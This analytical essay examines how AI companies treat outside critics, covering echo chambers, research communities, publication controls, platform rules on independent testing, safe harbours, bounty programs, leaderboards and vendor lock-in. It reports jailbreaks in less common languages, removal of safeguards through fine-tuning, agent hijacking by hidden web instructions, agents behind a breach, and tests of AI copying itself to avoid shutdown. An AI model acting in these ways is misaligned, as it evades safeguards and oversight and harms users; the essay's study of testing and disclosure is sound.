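Bubbles can form by accident, because people choose their contacts for one purpose and then rely on them for another. An engineer who gets her news from a chat channel of forty reliable, well-informed colleagues may never learn how hospitals misuse triage software, because none of them follows the subject. Hearing the same view from all forty can also make her too confident in it. Nguyen compares this to Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of a newspaper to check that its story is true.

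An echo chamber depends on members trusting each other more than they trust outsiders. To belong, a person has to accept certain core beliefs, including reasons to distrust anyone who rejects them. In most echo chambers, insiders also defend against criticism by predicting it, which the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption. Suppose a manager tells new staff that jealous academics will call any successful model dangerous. When an academic does so, the prediction has come true, and staff have a reason to trust the manager more.

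More information therefore fixes a bubble but not an echo chamber. A company whose staff have never met its critics can invite those critics to give a talk. If the staff already believe the critics are dishonest, the talk may only strengthen that belief. Nguyen rejects studies that claim to disprove echo chambers by showing that people read news from both political sides, because people can read a source without trusting it.

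Nguyen developed this account from research on American conservative talk radio, and he thinks people usually build or maintain echo chambers deliberately. No comparable evidence shows that AI companies do so. However, he believes he has seen echo chambers forming in certain academic subdisciplines, among other places, and he accepts that one community can both leave people out and discredit them.

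### What distrust does to a warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much difference distrust makes. It works with odds, so a probability of 0.1 becomes odds of 1 to 9:

odds after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm | unsafe) / P(alarm | safe)

The numbers in this example are invented. A listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is unsafe. A critic she trusts would raise an alarm 90% of the time if the system were unsafe and 10% of the time if it were safe. Because an alarm is nine times as likely if the system is unsafe, hearing one raises her odds that it is unsafe from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

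Now suppose the listener gives only a 0.2 chance that the critic is sincere, and thinks insincere critics raise alarms 90% of the time regardless of the facts. Then:

P(alarm | unsafe) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.90

P(alarm | safe) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74

The likelihood ratio is now about 1.2 instead of 9, so the same alarm raises her estimate only from 0.1 to about 0.12. A listener in a bubble, who never heard the alarm, would still be at 0.1, but she would move to 0.5 if she were told about it and trusted the critic.

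The alarm also costs the distrusted critic some of the little trust he had. Overall, a sincere critic raises alarms 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) and an insincere one 90% of the time. After hearing the alarm, the listener's estimate that he is sincere falls from 0.2 to about 0.05:

0.2 × 0.18 / (0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05

This is a numerical example of evidential preemption. It would take about eleven such critics, each judged separately, to have the same effect as one trusted critic. If the listener believes that all eleven are repeating one another, she can count them as one critic and stay at 0.12.

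Too much trust in colleagues causes the opposite error. Suppose the trusted critic's alarm leaves the listener with a 0.5 probability that the system is unsafe, and an equally reliable colleague then tells her it is safe. Her estimate should return to 0.1. It should stay there if two more colleagues only repeat what the first one told them, but if she mistakes them for independent sources, her estimate falls to about 0.001.

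The discount is rational if the distrust is justified. If four in five critics of this kind would raise an alarm whatever the facts, 0.12 is the right answer, and a listener who jumped to 0.5 would be gullible. Nguyen similarly argues that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most of the people around him. So a company that dismisses a critic is not necessarily closed-minded. That depends on whether it distrusts him because of his record or only because he is an outsider.

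A critic can become more credible by sometimes reporting good news. In the same example, if he examines a system that the listener knows is safe and raises no alarm, her estimate that he is sincere rises from 0.2 to 0.69. His next alarm then raises her estimate that the system in question is unsafe from 0.1 to 0.22. This gives auditors a reason to publish favourable findings as well as damning ones, although in practice the listener can rarely be sure which systems are safe.

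### How separate the research communities are

Researchers who worry about harm from AI tend to belong to one of two camps. The AI safety camp mostly studies how to understand and control highly capable systems, and many of its members fear a catastrophe. The AI ethics camp mostly studies harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a criticism of each camp. Critics of AI safety say that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people AI is hurting now, while critics of AI ethics say that engineers cannot act on vague calls for justice.

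To measure the distance between the camps, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 216 keywords, had a language model discard irrelevant results, and kept 6,442. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

The researchers found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics camp. If authors with a single label had paired up at random, the figure would have been about half. Co-authorship chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

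Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, which they take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when the camp labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration probably reflects the general importance of prolific authors and has little to do with the divide.

Co-authorship is also a poor measure of whether people listen to each other. A safety researcher can read an ethics paper, accept its findings and never write anything with its authors. Specialists in most pairs of fields rarely collaborate, and the study doesn't compare safety and ethics with any other pair. The labels may also separate the two camps too sharply, since just over half of the authors in the network had keywords from both in their papers.

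*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) raises a more serious problem with the labels. Silva matched 4,317 of the papers to a new dataset and reclassified them, using a narrower definition of safety that covers only highly capable systems. The two classifications agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers but only 27.3% of the safety papers. Most of the remaining safety papers were about general reliability or ordinary machine learning. Roytburg and Miller may therefore have measured the gap between ethics researchers and technical researchers in general, more than the gap between two groups that both worry about AI.

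Silva's own evidence concerns what the camps write about. A language model sorted 69,290 accepted papers by title and abstract, and a second model agreed with it on about 95% of a sample. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11% of the safety papers, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Part of this difference comes from the sorting rules, which put most work on social bias in the ethics category. The dataset also leaves out rejected papers, so it can't show whether safety reviewers rejected such work or never received it.

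The same division appears in many developers' safety frameworks, the documents that state which risks trigger extra safeguards. According to Silva, these generally cover weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, and most have no trigger for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. If an outsider proved that a model puts Black job applicants at a disadvantage, most frameworks would not require the company to act, even if everyone there believed her. The company might still act for other reasons, such as discrimination law.

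Ethnographic and historical research can describe how a community comes to share its assumptions, which counting papers cannot do. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, examines four areas where AI safety researchers form their ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, technical research, and prize competitions. It argues that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. This could create a bubble. A newcomer gets career advice from members, learns from their forum which questions matter, and enters a competition that other members judge. The newcomer could do all this without ever encountering a good objection that a sociologist published in an academic journal.

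The study describes one community in detail and explicitly excludes close study of others, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics, economics or any other field. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper presented in August 2026, offers some evidence of openness in its map of collaborations, which shows researchers with mixed credentials connecting universities and companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* grants that building a separate intellectual world freed the field from some of academia's baggage, but suggests that it may have lost some of academia's strengths too.

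None of these studies measures distrust, so they are better evidence of bubbles than of echo chambers. The evidence of distrust is mostly anecdotal, and not all of it concerns developers. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how institutions assess risk, criticises a *Nature* editorial that compared warnings about all-powerful AI to a magician's sleight of hand and said they benefited technology firms. Readers who accept that explanation will see each new warning as more marketing.

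Developers listen to other critics but consider their concerns less important. When Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton about the risks that the researcher Timnit Gebru had described, he replied that machines becoming smarter than people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. He did not accuse her of dishonesty, and better information or more trust would not necessarily change his ranking.

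### What companies let their researchers publish

Company researchers usually need permission to publish, which affects what everyone else can learn. In the best-known case, Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues in 2020 on the risks of large language models. Silva says the paper led Google to fire Gebru, but Google has said she resigned. The paper came out in 2021.

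Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to present its technology in a negative light. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some strategic papers on generative AI for six months. Such a delay can protect a commercial lead without hiding bad news, but a request to change a paper's tone is harder to justify as protecting that lead.

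A company that chooses which studies its staff may publish can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose staff complete ten studies and five find a problem. If the company allows all five favourable studies to be published but only one of the others, readers will see a problem in one study out of six, although half of the ten found one. This selection may also mislead staff on other teams.

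Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, researchers at the nonprofit Data & Society, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say (quoted in Hendrix, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, 2024). This is an interpretation, and there is little hard evidence for it. Public knowledge of company reviews of research papers comes largely from staff who talked to journalists, and nobody outside the companies can count the papers these reviews have stopped.

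### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 staff at AI companies publicly endorsed the main fear of the companies' critics, which shows that these companies are not full echo chambers. In a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", they warned of a real risk that AI could advance too fast for people to understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers, as well as senior scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind.

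The statement shows that a warning about the whole industry can spread widely within it. It is weaker evidence that staff can safely criticise their employers, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, it named no company's failings, and it asked for preparations for a possible slowdown, not for a slowdown now. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this careful wording was one reason so many people could sign.

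The signers were also a small minority of staff. Thezvi quotes estimates of 9.8% at Anthropic (546 people), 3.3% at OpenAI (350) and 1.9% at Google DeepMind (199). These percentages are approximate because they are based on LinkedIn staff numbers.

Staff who didn't sign may still agree with the statement, since many may not have seen it on its first day. A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names from a statement that their own executives had signed. Some probably wanted privacy, but others may have feared consequences.

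A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that the industry might have to pace AI development. Outsiders had been warning about runaway agents for years, so the accident seems to have influenced him more than their arguments did. Work on the statement may have begun before the accident.

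Companies can also be right to discount outsiders. Superforecasters are people with excellent forecasting records. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, they gave only a 9.7% probability to results on AI tests that AI systems later achieved, according to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Specialists in the tournament underestimated progress too. A developer that had trusted the superforecasters' general skill over its own staff's view of the technology could have prepared too late.

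### What happened when opponents worked together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree investigate their dispute together under agreed rules. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had organised the 2022 tournament, ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the results.

The project had 22 participants. The 11 "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

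The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate may explain little of that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention to AI risk among politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

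Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for why so little changed.

The study found moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups disagreed because each was in a bubble and had engaged too little with the other's arguments. Participants had put in many hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. For example, a concerned participant with a forecast of 25% might drop to 6.2% after a yes and rise to 29.7% after a no. If a yes has a 20% chance, the average is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), so the forecast doesn't change until the answer arrives. One of the best real questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap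 between a typical pair of participants.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute was about speed. The median date by which the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

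The sceptics and the concerned participants had different worldviews. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out others.

Two groups that start this far apart can still disagree after seeing much of the same evidence, even if they trust each other completely. By Bayes' rule, someone at 0.1% would need evidence over 300 times likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not to reach 25%. However, whether a participant's own peers would change their minds was a highly informative crux for both groups. This may reflect a sensible use of other people's judgement or social pressure, and Rosenberg and colleagues could not distinguish between the two.

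The project had only 22 hand-picked participants, so it provides little evidence about AI researchers in general. It also posed an unusually hard question, since no experiment can settle the chance of extinction by 2100. Disputes about specific faults should be easier to resolve, because a company can check an auditor's claim that, for example, a safety filter is off. The sceptics also said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory.

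Experience elsewhere is a little more encouraging. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said their beliefs had changed somewhat, 24% said they had not, and about 41% said it was complicated, often because the work had shown when each side's theory held. These figures are self-reported, and people may not notice or admit that they have changed their minds.

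Argument can sometimes persuade even people who distrust official sources. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations with a language model weakened conspiracy beliefs, even when participants thought they were talking to a person. This counts against a strict reading of Nguyen's claim that exposure is useless in an echo chamber, though a person can believe a conspiracy theory without belonging to an echo chamber. Responding to someone's own reasons may be more persuasive than presenting general facts.

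Nguyen proposes rebuilding trust first. His example is Derek Black, whose father raised him to lead a white nationalist movement. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson kept inviting Black to dinner, and Black gradually came to trust him and abandoned the movement. One story cannot show how often this works, and Nguyen admits he does not know how to produce such trust reliably.

Embedding evaluators in a company might build trust, since engineers can see whether the outsiders are careful and fair, but this would help only the few evaluators the company admits.

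## Platform rules against independent testing

Researchers without special access from an AI company can still open an account and test its public product. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites outsiders who got past a model's safety measures by writing in less widely used languages. Others removed the safeguards through a company's own fine-tuning service, in ways the company could not detect. But companies' terms of service often forbid the tests most likely to find problems.

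Nobody needs special permission to ask a chatbot ordinary questions by hand and criticise the answers. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users own the answers they receive. Researchers can also download open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, and attack them on their own computers, where no company can close their account. Longpre and colleagues wrote that this made Llama popular for research, although tests on Llama can't show how ChatGPT behaves.

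### One test, from sign-up to publication

Suppose a psychologist suspects that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers who mention self-harm. She plans to ask it several thousand questions, try a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) and publish the failure rate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules would affect almost every step of her plan.

An independent tester has to give OpenAI accurate details when she signs up, so she can't pose as a 14-year-old to see how the service responds to a user that age. She also can't share the account with an assistant.

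The psychologist's first question may already break a rule. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in late November 2026, bans using its products to promote or facilitate self-harm and gives "soliciting methods" as an example. She doesn't want to promote self-harm, but she has to ask the chatbot for a method to find out whether it would supply one.

She also has to ask enough questions to catch rare failures. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times, she needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). OpenAI's terms for individuals ban extracting answers automatically and getting around rate limits, so she would have to ask by hand, which would take a month at 100 questions a day.

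She could pay for the API, the service for software developers, and use a script to send her questions. But the API may lack the standing instructions and filters of the app that teenagers use. Longpre and colleagues point out that even in the app, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused to answer or a separate filter blocked the reply.

Jailbreaking is the clearest breach of platform rules. OpenAI bans users from bypassing its "protective measures or safety mitigations", and in June 2025 it had the same rule for business and API customers. Anthropic bans jailbreaking without its prior authorisation.

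Anthropic may restrict or close a researcher's account if it suspects that she has broken its policy. OpenAI can do so if it determines that she broke its terms or that her use could harm someone, though it lets her appeal. Opening a second account to finish the study would break Anthropic's rule against evading bans. She could also lose access for all her other research.

A company may update its model while an independent researcher is still testing it. Suppose she gets six dangerous answers in the first 1,500 questions and one in the next 1,500, after an update. The update may have helped, but if it made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about one time in eight. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes to its terms that seriously disadvantage users, but makes no such promise about changes in a model's behaviour.

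A researcher who is ready to publish may worry about a lawsuit. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer, and a copyright law, the DMCA, lets them sue over bypassing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues say it is unclear how these laws apply to attacks on AI models. They cite legal action against security researchers, and OpenAI's attempt to have a New York Times lawsuit dismissed on the ground that the newspaper's tests of OpenAI's model amounted to hacking. An organisation that uses OpenAI's services also agrees to cover the company's losses if a third party sues over that use, so a university's lawyers may want to stop a study before it starts.

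The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover the psychologist, since she is looking for bad advice rather than a way to break into a computer. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (schemes that pay people who report flaws), says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

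Suppose a psychologist studies how often a model gives dangerous answers. A year later, another researcher tries to repeat the study, but the company has withdrawn the model. If the new model gives fewer dangerous answers, outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or the psychologist was wrong from the start. OpenAI promises advance notice and a refund for prepaid services that it discontinues, but this doesn't help anyone reproduce a result. Longpre and colleagues list continued access to an unchanged model among the things that rigorous research needs.

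### The safe harbour proposal of 2024

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments in March 2024. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its system in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts. Both are needed because a researcher whom the company has promised not to sue can still lose her account halfway through a study.

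In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, avoid disrupting the service and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The protection would cover research on any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and misinformation. Existing safe harbours mostly covered conventional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to accounts.

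The proposal's most important condition was that a company should not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. Longpre and colleagues suggested two approaches to account suspensions. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or companies could offer an independent appeal after a suspension. They acknowledged that the first approach would fail if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics.

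The researchers knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted images. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and some companies also block their credit cards and email addresses. This evidence came from the researchers' own experience and informal talks with colleagues. It leaves out people who never started a study because they feared the consequences, so it can't show how common the problem was.

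According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of the seven developers examined offered comprehensive protection for such research. The Federation of American Scientists reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in the same month calling for a safe harbour. Leading companies had promised at the White House the previous July to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

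After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety, although its exact scope remained unclear.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's safe harbours

As written, OpenAI's protection is still the broader of the two. In November 2025 OpenAI's bug bounty rules included a promise of safe harbour for "model issues research" that followed them, and a clause giving them precedence over conflicting agreements. A researcher who tests a jailbreak within those rules therefore has a good argument that the ban in the terms of use doesn't apply. In June 2026 OpenAI's disclosure page still referred researchers to the bounty programme for detailed rules.

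OpenAI's rules don't make it entirely clear when a researcher who finds a jailbreak may publish it. The bug bounty rules require people to keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. But OpenAI tells people to report jailbreaks through a separate form because it doesn't treat them as ordinary bugs. The researcher would have to ask whether the confidentiality rule covers her jailbreak.

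Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" (deliberate attacks to find flaws) from the vulnerabilities it covers. The promise not to sue applies to research that follows the policy, so someone who emails a jailbreak can't safely rely on that promise. Anthropic also decides in its "sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith. Its bounty rules on HackerOne had the same wording in May 2026, two years after Longpre and colleagues objected to it.

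Anthropic does authorise some attacks through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). Accepted applicants get free access to a model with the same filters as the live product. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of requests, and test them on harmful questions about biology. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they need Anthropic's consent to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, but a permanent restriction lets the company decide whether the public ever learns how its safeguards failed.

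In March 2026, OpenAI launched a bounty program for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It covers AI agents that take harmful actions, including agents that an attacker has hijacked with hidden instructions. A hijacking must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, even though it could affect 1,000 people if 10,000 people's agents read the same web page. The program excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them. OpenAI may reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix, conditions that probably exclude most cases of bias.

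*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. All five banned abuse of the platform, which often included breaking safeguards and evading bans. Google's rules were spread over several documents, which made it hard to tell which applied to Gemini. Some restrictions also affect researchers who want to study what people do with a model. Anthropic bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a researcher may be unable to test how unfairly such a system would judge job applicants.

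Davidson and colleagues studied documents and did not interview researchers or measure enforcement. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy loosely, so the companies may stop fewer studies than their written rules prohibit. The rules can still deter cautious researchers, who can't count on a company continuing to overlook a breach. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight.

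### A shared system for reporting flaws

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so reporting it to only one company may leave most users exposed. In 2025 Longpre and another group of researchers proposed a common reporting system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The system had three parts: a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers, a disclosure programme at each developer that covers a broad range of flaws and includes a safe harbour, and a coordination centre that passes reports to everyone affected.

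Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's safety bounty covers more than conventional security bugs, and in 2026 HackerOne published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a template that any company can adopt. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms, promises not to sue, and agrees to confirm that the research was in good faith if someone else sues. The template covers unintended outcomes as well as security flaws, so it could protect the psychologist's study. But researchers must report their research to the company while its programme is active, and the template contains no procedure for restoring a suspended account.

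The coordination centre seems furthest from adoption. Anthropic asks researchers who find a vulnerability in several AI services to send a separate report to each company. Security experts give each software flaw a public number so that everyone can track the same problem, but OpenAI's policy on assigning these numbers excludes jailbreaks and other model safety flaws.

Confidentiality terms can also make it harder to share findings between companies. Anthropic's general disclosure policy allows researchers to report similar vulnerabilities to other companies, but its jailbreak bounty rules bar participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without consent. A participant whose jailbreak also worked on a rival's model would be wise to get written permission before warning the rival.

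### Leaderboards and the best of many versions

People who can't run their own tests often rely on public rankings. Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, shows users answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

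P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

Here s_A and s_B are the models' scores. A lead of 100 points means A should win about 64% of votes, and a lead of 15 points means about 52%.

Each score contains some luck, because a different set of voters would have given a slightly different result. A vendor can exploit this by entering many versions privately and publishing only the best score. If n versions are equally good, with true score μ and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the best one is expected to score:

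E(best) = μ + σ × mₙ

The factor mₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. With ten equally good versions and noise of 10 points, the highest score is expected to be about 15 points too high. Four times as many votes would halve the noise and cut the expected error to about 8 points.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and submit only the final version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. By the formula above, that gain would require a spread of about 65 points between versions, some of which could reflect real differences in quality. Picking a better version improves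 the company's product, so only the part of the gain that comes from luck is misleading.

The researchers also entered several private variants on the real site and found that choosing among them could improve a ranking even when the underlying models were identical. This result is stronger evidence of a misleading gain than the simulation.

LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, disputed the paper when it came out. It argued that any developer could submit more models, so a company that tested fewer had not been treated unfairly. That answers the complaint about favouritism if the offer was equal, but even if every company tested ten versions, the best of ten scores would still be too high. Readers would also need to know how many versions each company had tried.

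An operator could fix most of this by discarding the votes from private testing and scoring the released version from scratch. If it kept the old votes and they made up a quarter of the total, roughly a quarter of the error would remain, or about 4 points in the example. It could also publish the number of versions each vendor had tested, which would take almost no effort.

### Which rules could be narrower

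Companies have good reasons for many of these restrictions. A request for help with a biological weapon looks the same whether a scientist or a terrorist sends it, and anyone can claim to be a researcher. Anyone who reads a published jailbreak can use it until the company fixes it. Tests can expose other users' private data, large automated studies use expensive computing, and staff have to review suspicious accounts.

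Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour can depend on a later review of what researchers did. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud could not claim protection by calling it research. This works well for most subjects, but a later review can't undo the release of instructions for a pathogen. Companies should probably keep requiring prior approval for tests involving biological and chemical weapons and for the most dangerous hacking tests, but they have more room to change their other rules.

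| Rule | What it protects | A narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| No bypassing of safeguards without permission | People whom a misused model could harm | Outside the most dangerous subjects, let researchers test first and report promptly |
| No automated collection of answers | Computing capacity and the model itself, which rivals could imitate | Allow scripts on registered research accounts, up to a fixed number of queries |
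| Suspension on suspicion | The ability to stop abuse quickly | Suspend at once, then give a reason and a prompt independent review |
| The company alone judges good faith | The company, against extortion and false excuses | Publish the criteria and let an outside reviewer settle disputes |
| No disclosure of fixed jailbreaks | Other systems on which the same prompt may work | After a deadline, allow publication of the flaw and its failure rate without the working prompt |

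The company can keep its bans on taking other people's data and on evading a justified suspension. It can also keep requiring honest registration if it supplies test accounts that work like a teenager's, so that the psychologist doesn't have to lie about her age.

Researchers can't replicate a result on a model that has been withdrawn, even if they have permission to test it, so replication requires a separate commitment from the company. The company could store the weights of each widely used version for a few years and run it for a limited time when a researcher wants to check a published result. It would not have to keep every old model available to the public, which would be expensive and, for some models, possibly unsafe. An outside body could decide which requests deserve the computing time, so that the company couldn't reject only the ones that might embarrass it.

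## What it costs customers to leave a vendor

An independent tester who proves that a model has a fault may still be unable to make the vendor fix it. Paying customers have more leverage because they can switch to another vendor, the choice Hirschman called exit. But a customer who has built a product around one model may face vendor lock-in, where leaving costs more than putting up with the fault. If the vendor knows this, it has little reason to take a complaint seriously.

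### How much worse the terms can get

Let K be the one-off cost of switching, T the number of months the customer plans over, and d the monthly loss from worse terms or an unfixed fault. Leaving pays if the losses avoided exceed the cost of the move:

d × T > K

The vendor can therefore worsen its terms by up to K/T a month before the customer gains by leaving.

Consider a hypothetical hospital that runs its triage tool on one vendor's model. Switching vendors would cost $300,000, and the hospital compares its options over 12 months. The vendor could raise its price by just under $25,000 a month, or leave a fault in place that costs the hospital that much in staff time, and the hospital would still save money by staying. Halving the switching cost to $150,000 would halve that limit to $12,500 a month.

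Those figures are correct only if the move is instant. If it takes four months and the hospital puts up with the fault in the meantime, it has only eight months to recover its $300,000, and the limit rises to $37,500.

Whether a vendor fixes a fault depends on how many customers would otherwise leave. Suppose it has 100 customers, with switching costs spread evenly between zero and $600,000, and the fault costs each of them $10,000 a month. Over a year each loses $120,000, so the 20 customers who can switch for less than that will leave. If each brings in $20,000 a month in profit, the vendor loses $400,000 a month. If switching costs were half as high, 40 customers would leave and the vendor would lose $800,000 a month. If fixing the fault costs $500,000 a month, the vendor gains by fixing it only when switching costs are at the lower level.

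Cheaper switching helps correct only faults that hurt the customer itself. If the triage tool gives bad advice to patients who speak little English, the hospital may lose too little to consider moving, even at half the cost. Cheaper switching would also make it easier for a company annoyed by a vendor's safety filter to move to a vendor without one. And if every vendor's model has the same fault, switching won't fix it.

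Vendors compete for new customers, who aren't locked in yet, and may offer them early discounts that make up for worse terms later. These discounts compensate the buyer but not anyone else harmed by a fault in the product.

### Where the costs come from

In the hospital example, the $300,000 might break down like this (again with invented figures):

| Work | Cost | Why it is necessary |
|---|---|---|
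| Rewriting prompts and code | $70,000 | Staff tuned the wording to the old model's habits |
| Repeating tests and clinical review | $110,000 | The new model makes different mistakes |
| Retraining a customised model | $50,000 | The old vendor keeps the weights |
| Rebuilding agent tools | $50,000 | The old tools run only on one platform |
| Moving records and stored memory | $20,000 | The new vendor uses a different format |

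A hospital that switches models can copy its prompts, but it has to retest them all. An instruction that stops one model from giving overconfident diagnoses may make another refuse to answer at all. If two doctors each review 2,000 sample cases at ten minutes per case, the review takes about 667 hours. At $150 an hour, that costs $100,000, plus another $10,000 for computing and administration.

**Memory** makes it harder for individuals, as well as companies, to leave a vendor. An assistant that has worked with someone for a year may have stored her preferences, her projects and the names of her colleagues. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, but a new assistant has to extract the useful facts from them, and it may pick different facts from those the old one stored.

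**Fine-tuned models** are even harder to move. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through the vendor's service can use the resulting model but usually can't download it, because the weights would reveal the vendor's own model. The customer can reuse the training examples elsewhere, but has to pay for the training again and check the new model. When the vendor retires the underlying model, it normally retires the customised version too.

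**Agent tools** also make customers dependent on how a particular platform works. In August 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would shut down its Assistants API a year later. The API stored conversation threads and ran tools on OpenAI's servers, so developers who relied on it had to rebuild part of their software even if they stayed with OpenAI.

A large discount can make it expensive to move even a small part of the work. Suppose a firm's monthly usage would cost $100,000 at list price, but the firm pays $80,000 because it has promised all its work to one vendor. If it moves 30% to a rival, it loses the discount and pays the full $70,000 for the rest. The rival would have to do $30,000 worth of work for $10,000 to match the old bill. Vendors have a decent argument for such discounts, since predictable demand helps them plan expensive computing capacity, but the discounts make it much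 harder for customers to try a second supplier.

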